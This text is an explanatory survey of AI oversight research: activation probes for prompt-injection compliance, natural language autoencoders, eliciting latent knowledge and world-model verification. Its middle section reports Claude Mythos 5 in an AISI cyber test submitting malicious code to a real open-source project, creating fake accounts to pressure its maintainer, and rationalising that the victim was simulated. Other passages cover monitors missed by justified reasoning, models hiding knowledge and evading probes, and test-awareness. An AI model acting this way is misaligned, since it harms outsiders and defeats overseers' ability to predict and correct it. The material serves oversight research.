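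Sinha then trained probes on the exposed cases alone, using only activations from before the call. The same type of probe improved from 0.672 to 0.763, and a different type, logistic regression, reached 0.853, so the change of comparison accounts for only part of the rise to 0.853. A simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in the visible text reached 0.855. Sinha's agent always produced the same call from the same text, so the text was in principle enough to predict the call.

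When Sinha asked the model to judge the same text, it detected exposure with an AUROC of 0.985 but predicted its own compliance with an AUROC of only 0.615.

Results on two other models differed for the first kind of training but were similar for the second. All the compliance figures here come from before the call.

| Model | Exposure, probe trained on all cases | Compliance, probe trained on all cases | Compliance, logistic probe trained on exposed cases | Compliance, text classifier trained on exposed cases |
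|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

The first probe on Mistral predicted compliance fairly well but ranked clean cases above exposed ones 72% of the time. Sinha points out that 313 of the 353 cases without an unsafe call were exposed, so the probe learned mostly from the difference between complying and not complying. But that proportion can't fully explain the result, because it was almost the same for OLMo (279 of 319), whose probe detected exposure well.

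Even the retrained probes would produce many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe Qwen cases, the logistic probe also flags 34% of the exposed cases in which the agent behaves safely.

### Negative results and a possible explanation

Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. According to Sinha, they found a direction in the activations that perfectly separated two constructed sets of examples, but it flagged none of 143 contexts from just before the agent's turn and none of 342 further cases where the model went on to act unsafely. Their best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801.

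Sinha suggests that the conflict could come from which examples the probes were trained to tell apart. A probe trained on constructed examples learns whatever separates them most easily, which may be whether an attack is present rather than how the agent responds. Sinha's first probe on Qwen failed in this way, but training on cases where the agent was exposed to an attack recovered a signal from the same activations.

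However, Sinha didn't retrain any probes on Fomin and colleagues' data, so this explanation remains untested there. The failures also look different, since Sinha's probe raised alarms in nearly every exposed case and Fomin and colleagues' probe in none. Both failures could come from probes that detect a situation, if that situation was present in Sinha's cases and absent from the others. Testing this would require retraining on Fomin and colleagues' data with a comparison between unsafe and safe actions in similar situations.

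If attacks tend to come at a particular step of a task, even an exposure probe could learn to detect the step instead of the attack. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, therefore also compare each attacked step with the same step of a clean run. Dong and colleagues found that probes trained on few examples rely on such shortcuts, and that larger training sets reduce this reliance.

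### Needing a tool and calling it

A probe for attacks might also be detecting that the agent is about to need a tool, since the activations contain that information even when there is no attacker. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks ranging from easy sums to questions about invented events. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without one. Linear probes predicted whether a tool was necessary before the model wrote anything, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96.

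The models often acted otherwise. Most of the errors were unnecessary calls, such as the 1,482 that Llama-3.3-70B made on 750 easy tasks. But when the researchers told the same model to reason about whether it needed a tool, it said it would call one and then made almost no valid calls. Its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, although the probe's AUROC for this model was 0.936. Under that instruction, an overseer who predicted a call whenever the probe indicated a need would usually have been wrong.

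"Knowing" may also be too strong a word for what the probe detected, because part of the signal may be how difficult a question looks. In a test on one model, Sun and colleagues used a probe to decide when to suggest a tool, and the model answered 84.8% of questions correctly. When they used a probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, the model answered 82.2% correctly with about as many tool calls.

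*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) proposes comparing a similar probe's reading with the agent's planned action, so that an overseer can review cases where a tool call seems missing or unnecessary. Tatsat and Shater removed some of the features the probe relied on and checked whether its reading changed. They note that this tests the probe but doesn't show that those features control the agent's tool calls.

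### How early the decision forms

If the agent reasons before it acts, there may be no decision to read at the moment of exposure. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed agents to the point where they first read planted text, and let each continue several times. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that the agent complies from situation *s*, and *ȳ* is the average compliance rate, the share of the variation in outcomes already settled at that point is

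$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

When two situations are equally common, *V* is 1 if the agent always complies in one and never in the other, and 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25 if it complies 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. No probe that reads the activations at that moment can account for more than a fraction *V* of the variance in compliance.

For Qwen3-8B, *V* was 0.91 without written reasoning and 0.62 with it. In the banking tasks, the share began at 0.66 and rose to 0.78 after 30% of the reasoning and 0.87 after 70%. The agent often mentioned the planted text early on, including in nearly half of the runs in which it later resisted, so noticing the text is a poor predictor of the decision.

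An overseer can get a clearer warning just before an agent acts. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests a setting in which one agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and another keeps asking for it over up to 20 rounds. On Qwen3-32B, a probe read before each reply identified the leaking reply with an AUROC of 0.96 on the development data. The probe scored 0.75 when read one call earlier, and was close to chance (0.53) at predicting whether the agent would ever leak.

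In separate test conversations, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of the calls in conversations where the agent never gave in. These false alarms add up over a long conversation, so an overseer who stopped the agent at the first alarm would have interrupted 59% of those conversations.

When the agent shared the secret right after reading it, the probe raised an alarm at least 97% of the time, whether or not the agent's rules allowed the disclosure. The overseer would still need a separate plan check to tell whether a disclosure was allowed.

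### Turning activations into sentences

Unlike probes, natural language autoencoders produce an open-ended description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation *h* into a text *z*. The second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation *R*(*z*). Training reduces the error

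$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^{2}$$

so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activation. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions can suggest why an agent acted as it did. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. A separate method of tracing the model's calculations supported this explanation.

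The verbaliser can invent details (confabulation). For a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. The training permits this because a wrong detail on the right subject can still help the reconstructor find the right activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows that a text is enough to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation truthfully. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but which was worse than linear probes at classifying the same activations.

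Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. By contrast, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased in the open models they studied. These tests mostly check claims against the text the model has read, and an overseer can't check claims about what the model intends that way.

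In Sinha's experiment, the descriptions lost most of the information about compliance. A classifier trained on them reached an AUROC of 0.570, or 0.704 with three descriptions per activation, compared with 0.853 for the logistic probe on the activations. One description from the yoga-calendar task mentioned a savings balance that was not in the task. Sinha tested only one verbaliser, for a fairly small model, so larger ones may do better.

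### When activations add to the transcript

Activations have so far added little to predictions of compliance when the overseer can read the full transcript. On user tasks not seen in training, Sinha's logistic probe and text classifier scored 0.795 and 0.780 on Qwen, 0.905 each on OLMo, and 0.856 and 0.806 on Mistral, where the gap was largest. On Raghav's test conversations, the probe scored 0.98 and a text classifier scored 0.96. Jia and colleagues found that probes were no better than text classifiers during the first fifth of the reasoning.

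The comparison is fair only if the text classifier is good. Raghav's probe caught 82% of leaks, while a commercial monitor that read the same conversations without special training caught 26% at a similar false-alarm rate. Most of the probe's advantage came from training on labelled examples, which also made the simple text classifier effective.

Activations are more useful when the transcript is incomplete or omits what matters. An overseer may see a version with the planted text removed, or have no access to the agent's reasoning. The reasoning can also leave out the decision. In one of Jia and colleagues' runs, the agent wrote only about an unclear request, then followed the planted instruction to change the account password. All six monitors that read its reasoning gave a score near zero. Monitors that saw four simulated continuations rated compliance almost certain, so simulation can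 also reveal what the reasoning leaves out. But simulation doesn't help with thoughts that never become actions. In 7 of 16 evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of activations indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that the model suspected a test, although it never wrote this down.

Once the agent has written its call, an overseer can use a simple rule to block a forbidden tool, but not to catch a permitted tool called with the wrong details, such as a payment to the wrong account. Yeats and colleagues probed the activations at the end of each written call and detected errors, including plausible but wrong values, with an AUROC above 0.80 for most of the models they analysed. Those were ordinary mistakes, however, and such a probe may not flag a call as an error if it correctly carries out a planted instruction.

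## A cyber test of Claude Mythos 5: when telling the model the truth did not change its actions

The agents in those injection tests went wrong because someone had planted an instruction for them to find. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, a language model that its developer, Anthropic, restricts to approved organisations, attacked a real person without any such instruction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the model's hacking skills on a simulated network at the time. AISI later replayed the attack, adding more and more facts about the person to the model's notes to see whether its actions would change.

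### The July test

The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to retrieve protected data called the flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards that normally limit the model's hacking were off. Cyber Daily reports two more conditions that may have contributed. AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and it had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because the need for that instruction had not been clear.

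According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, the agent submitted a malicious change to an open-source project on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic and stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert. They found no real-world harm, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls the incident serious.

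Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. At one point the agent concluded in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". But it still treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise, so its correct belief about the website did not determine what it believed about the developers.

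### Replays with corrected facts

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested the effect of better information. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the agent's full history with a summary, from which the agent continues. AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change. They first removed misleading words such as "persona", then added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was a real outsider beyond the authorised targets, and that the attack would have real consequences.

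The researchers tested nine numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16 in steps of two, and ran 25 replays with each, for a total of 225 per model. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was in scope.

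A simple version of the formula for *a*\* shows what an overseer might have expected. Suppose the flag is worth 10 points to the agent and harm to an outsider −100 (invented figures). Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the maintainer being an outsider. If the attack reaches the flag only when the maintainer belongs to the exercise, its value is

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

This agent should stop once *p* rises above about 0.09. An agent that ignored harm would value the attack at 10(1 − *p*), which also shrinks as *p* rises. If a harmless alternative had a 5% chance of reaching the flag, it would be worth 0.5 points, and even the agent that ignored harm should switch to it once *p* passed 0.95.

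With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate stayed the same. It continued the attack in all 25 replays that included 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so not all of these replays ended in a completed attack.

A direct prohibition had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which told the agent to undo its earlier actions against the maintainer, the agent continued in only 3 of 25 replays. The 16 clarifications had already placed the maintainer out of scope, so the section mainly added a command.

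The replays are an imperfect test of belief because the summary still contained the agent's own ranked list of next steps, most of which continued the attack. The agent may have been following its notes as well as pursuing the flag. But the separate questions used the same summary, and the list did not prevent correct answers to them.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

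### Answers that changed during the attack

The model's stated beliefs also changed as it acted. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. The results of its actions rarely supported this change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed those results without seeing the agent's reasoning, and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, in favour in one, and neither way in six.

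The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and all of those they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common kind, Mythos 5 took a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers, although many human programmers keep such files. Others were circular, such as the argument that the exercise must be solvable, so its designers must control the only route that looked open.

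Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning the model's conclusions depend partly on which ones would let it finish the task acceptably. They suspect that training rewarded such conclusions, but they don't have enough information about the training process to test this.

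This reverses the order assumed in the formula for *a*\*, which derives an action from a belief. If the attack under way also shapes the stated belief, a reading that an overseer takes before the attack may not be accurate during it.

### Why the facts made no difference

Several things could explain why an agent attacks after being told the truth. Anthropic points out on its alignment science blog that a model that doesn't recognise a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead.

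**The model did not believe what it was told.** The separate answers rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which Mythos 5 overlooked the clarifications or could not draw the obvious conclusion from them. Mythos 5 could still have come to disbelieve them during the task, and both the drifting answers and the invalid justifications support this. In a further experiment, the researchers told Mythos 5 to investigate the maintainer for several turns and then report. It answered "simulated" every time, while other models mostly answered "real". But the investigation itself took place in a simulation, so it is hard to say which answer was right.

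**It believed the facts but gave harm no weight.** This is harder to exclude, but it can't be the full explanation if the model believed all the clarifications. One was that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not reach the flag. Even an agent that didn't care about the maintainer would have had little reason to continue, unless it kept some doubt and thought its other options were hopeless. Such an agent also wouldn't need to argue that its victim was simulated, although a model may write excuses out of habit.

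**The goal of getting the flag outweighed the harm.** The same clarification is a problem for this explanation, and the goal did not override everything, since a single prohibition stopped the model in most of the replays where it otherwise behaved as before. The replays also can't show whether the model valued the flag highly or gave harm little weight, since either would make the attack look worthwhile. A version with an equally easy, harmless route to the flag could help, because an agent that gave harm some weight should prefer that route, while one that gave it none would have no reason to.

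**One possible explanation is that the model never applied its judgement while acting.** Across the models that attacked in the replays, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. This explanation fits the other attacking runs well, but not those in which a model considered harm and attacked anyway. Okcu and colleagues' agent showed a similar split between judgement and action on a much smaller scale when it walked into walls it could correctly report.

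No single explanation covers all the runs. The evidence best supports a combination in which the model could judge the situation correctly when asked, but often did not consider the question while attacking, and tended to reach a convenient answer when it did.

A probe could test part of this by checking, just before the model attacks, whether it represents the maintainer as a real outsider. Järviniemi and colleagues used only written reasoning and answers, and they acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify either. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which describes the model's safety testing, reports interpretability analyses from other tests. These indicate that the model is aware that reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. If that also held in AISI's test, it would count against the idea that the judgement was absent. But the model could have a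 general signal that an action breaks a rule without believing that this maintainer is real.

### What an overseer would have concluded

An overseer who questioned Mythos 5 about the fully corrected summary would often have learned that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But if the overseer had then predicted that the model would stop, they would have been wrong in every replay that left out the prohibition.

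Reading the model's reasoning would have helped to predict the attack but made it harder to judge, because the model claimed alongside its plan that the target was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident with the same problem. Anthropic found that its offline monitor, which reviews runs after the fact, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it. But in AISI's case, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

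A probe of the agent's beliefs would not necessarily have predicted its actions better than its answers did. If the probe had shown that the agent believed the maintainer was a real outsider, an overseer who assumed that it avoided harming outsiders would have made the same wrong prediction as one who relied on its answers. If the probe had shown that the agent believed the maintainer was part of the exercise, that would have helped to predict the attack, but the belief would still have been false. To check the plan, the overseer needed to know only what the agent was about to do and that the maintainer had no connection with the exercise. AISI could establish the second fact without consulting the model.

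### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

AISI also built a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave a model a hacking exercise and a record of failed attempts. The researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
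| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for text.

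In the replays of the July incident, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued it, even when given clarifications that led them to answer that the attack would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight at most in the others.

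The improvement in newer Claude models is hard to interpret because they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs in the larger evaluation, but it identified an alignment test 45% of the time when asked afterwards about the evaluation's purpose. Models that suspect an alignment test generally don't attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain in situations that the newer models don't recognise as tests.

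A model may also suspect that its surroundings are simulated, which may make an attack more likely, since nobody real would be harmed. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to real people. An overseer who wants to predict behaviour outside a test would need to read both suspicions, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 does not always voice its awareness of being evaluated. When a model does say it is in a simulation, that is not good evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found such awareness in 0.76% of real internal traffic.

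## Checking a proposed plan: the diamond vault and independent world models

AISI could judge the attack on the maintainer because it could find out for itself who the maintainer was. Other plans have consequences that an overseer can't work out but that the agent may have predicted accurately. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how an overseer could learn what the agent predicted.

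### A vault, a camera and a reporter

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. An AI system operates it using a predictor, a network that takes the camera's images so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many series of actions through the predictor, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best to them.

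Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The diamond would still look safe in the predicted video, so the system could choose this plan over one that actually protects it. Extra cameras help only until the system finds a plan that makes the diamond look safe on all of them.

To predict the camera's images after such tampering, the predictor must somehow account for it. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an extra output of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A reporter serves the same purpose as a probe, but it must answer questions for which nobody has reliable labels. The researchers who probed Othello-GPT knew the contents of every square, whereas people watching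 the vault can't tell a perfect fake from the diamond.

The obvious training set consists of easy cases, such as plans by a weaker AI whose tampering attempts are easy to spot. Two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that.

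| What the plan leads to | Predicted video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training set, so training may produce either reporter. If the people who label the cases make predictable mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes.

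### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested remedies on paper through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case is enough to reject a method, because they want a method that still works when AI systems are far more capable than people.

The builder can ask someone to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks only three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer in training. But the breaker can imagine a reporter that imitates a better observer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses. That reporter passes every training case and still fails when the AI exploits a physical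 effect that no person knows about. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor may have learned facts that would take far more computation to discover and explain in human terms.

The builder can also penalise reporters that are complicated or slow. A human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for every question, while a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. This favours the translator when the predictor is small, but if the predictor is enormous, finding and combining the relevant parts may take more work than imitating a person, whose model of the world stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues consider the speed penalty more promising than the complexity penalty, since a training set with hard enough problems might restore the translator's advantage.

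A third method penalises a reporter for relying on the predicted video, because the predictor should compute where the diamond is before it generates the images. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it can predict with certainty that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point is quicker than an honest one.

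The Alignment Research Center, which published the vault problem, later offered prizes for new methods. It received 197 proposals and gave out 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved that the difficulty is general. They call an answer *y* honest if the agent's own model of the world makes it at least as probable as any other answer *ŷ*, given what the agent observes (*o*):

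$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_{\text{agent}}(Y=\hat{y} \mid o)$$

Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. A training method that selects agents only by how well they do in training may then produce one that simulates the evaluator. This resembles the medical assistant example, where two models agreed on every training case but differed on new patients. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and an agent can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

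The first result shows what may happen, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour honest agents on grounds other than their answers, for example by examining their activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight of each answer is, then asking it for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The model must still extrapolate correctly from the evaluators it has seen to a better one.

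### When the agent's goal doesn't matter

As with the delivery robot, an overseer who has the complete plan can do without the agent's goal. Let the plan be the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub>, starting from state *s*<sub>0</sub>. The probability of ending in state *s*<sub>n</sub> is

$$P(s_n \mid s_0, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}} \; \prod_{t=1}^{n} T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

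Here *T* gives the true effects of each action, not those the agent expects. Unlike the formula for *a*\*, this one has no term *V* for the agent's values. An agent that wants to guard the diamond and one that wants to steal it get the same result if they take the same actions in the same state. So Christiano and colleagues ask the reporter about physical facts, such as whether the camera shows the real room, and not about what the AI is trying to do.

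The agent's goal matters again when the plan leaves some steps undecided. If a ten-step plan opens the vault for cleaning at step six and lets the agent choose the last four steps later, whether the diamond survives depends on those choices. The overseer can still judge the plan without knowing the goal by assuming the worst, and approve the first six steps only if nothing the agent could do before the next check would lose the diamond. This is safe but strict, because it also stops an agent that really intends to clean. A plan that reacts to events must likewise specify what the agent will do in each case.

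Agents also revise their plans, as the Sokoban agent did when researchers put a wall across its route. Approval covers only the plan the overseer checked, so separate software could carry out the approved steps exactly, or the overseer could repeat the check after every change.

Even if the plan is complete and the reporter is honest, the predictor may not represent whether the diamond is in the room. It is trained only to predict images. If the plan puts a still picture in front of the lens, the predictor has to represent the picture but not what is behind it, which no longer affects the video. The reporter could then truthfully say that the camera doesn't show the room, but have no information about whether the diamond is there. Asking about the camera is therefore safer than asking about the diamond. The Sokoban agents that apparently ignored the blue tile had a similar gap.

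The predictor's concepts may also differ from the overseer's. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseer asks whether there was miasma. A useful reporter should say yes if the guests caught flu, because that is what people have been calling miasma, and no if somebody poisoned them. The reporter has to translate between a wrong theory and a better one, and easy training cases may not teach it the right translation. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

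### Experiments on withheld knowledge

Researchers have tested parts of this problem on language models they trained to hide or misreport something. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name Bob appeared in the prompt. The researchers could often still recover the right answer by probing the middle layers.

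An overseer might raise an alarm when a model's internal activity looks unusual, without translating that activity. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many such detectors. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked for all the models and tasks.

Reading activations isn't always the best method either. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact but deny knowing it. For example, one model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the techniques that best helped an auditor guess the secret involved supplying the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue it, which doesn't require reading activations.

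Probes have improved since then. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested how well one could distinguish lies told by models with hidden goals from honest answers to control questions. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the best probe from an earlier study of the same seven kinds of model. The comparison is slightly uneven because the earlier figure averages over two base models and the new one uses only the later of the two. The new probe did slightly worse than the earlier one on models that hid their mathematical ability. Both figures cover only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed its goal, and these may be easier to detect than other lies.

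*AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of agents that ran on Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations for signs of falsified work. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. But at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe therefore shows that a second model can recognise falsification in a transcript, but it doesn't measure what the Gemini agents represented.

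A model can also learn to defeat the method. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that training can make a model evade the paper's readout of hidden knowledge, and recommends combining the readout with other checks. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, write that hidden knowledge is so easy to extract from earlier test models that success with them is weak evidence of success with more capable ones.

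In all of these tests the researchers know the hidden fact, so they can score every answer. The results make it plausible that a predictor's activations contain facts missing from its output. They don't show whether a reporter trained on easy cases becomes a direct translator, since that depends on how it answers in cases where nobody can tell which answer is right.

### A separate model of the world

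An overseer who doesn't trust the predictor can build another model and check the plan against it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of methods for doing this, each with three parts. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI or its plan meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

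For the vault, the world model might cover the doors, the wiring, the camera and the guards. The specification might require that the diamond have less than a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the building within a day. The verifier would then calculate the highest chance of this happening that the model allows if the plan is carried out. None of this requires access to the AI's activations or knowledge of its goal.

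Dalrymple and colleagues rank each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from Level 0 (none) to Level 5, where no model is necessary because the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator, such as the vault's own predictor, is at Level 1. Level 3 requires models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited. Verifiers range from Level 0 to Level 10, and only those at Level 8 or above give strong guarantees. Unlike ordinary testing, a Level 8 verifier can measure how much of the possible situations it has covered.

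Some applications are feasible because engineers can describe the surroundings well enough. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a rulebook as the specification and modeling the car, the road, the weather and other road users. Monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold during the drive, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they don't.

### Can a model cover everything relevant?

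The framework requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex for such a model.

They first point out that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan of *n* steps that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with a probability of at least

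$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With *ε* = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so long plans need very accurate models. The calculation is also only as reliable as the estimate of *ε*, which may be far too low if nobody knows about a tunnel under the vault. Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, the model can instead list everything they might do, and the plan must then be safe in every case. That protects against a wrong forecast of what a guard will do, but if the list includes a guard stealing the diamond, few plans will pass.

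The second reply is that complicated plans can make an AI dangerous only if it can predict their results, so accurate enough models must be possible. It seems right that such models can exist, but the accurate one may be inside the AI's network. An overseer trying to read it would face the reporter problem again.

Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write them down where experts can criticise them, though doing so doesn't help with a fact that none of the experts thinks of.

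### Scientist AI

The world model can be trained instead of built by human engineers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training one with no goals of its own, called Scientist AI. One part generates causal theories to explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, answers questions with probabilities and keeps no memory between questions.

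Such a system could act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and blocking the action above a set limit. It would average over all the theories *M* that fit the data *D*:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan}, D) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan}, M)$$

As an invented example, suppose one theory of the vault has a 90% probability of being right, and under it the plan has a 0.1% chance of losing the diamond. A second theory has a 10% probability of being right, and under it the chance is 50%. The weighted average is about 5%. A guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the plan, but one that used only the more likely theory would let it pass.

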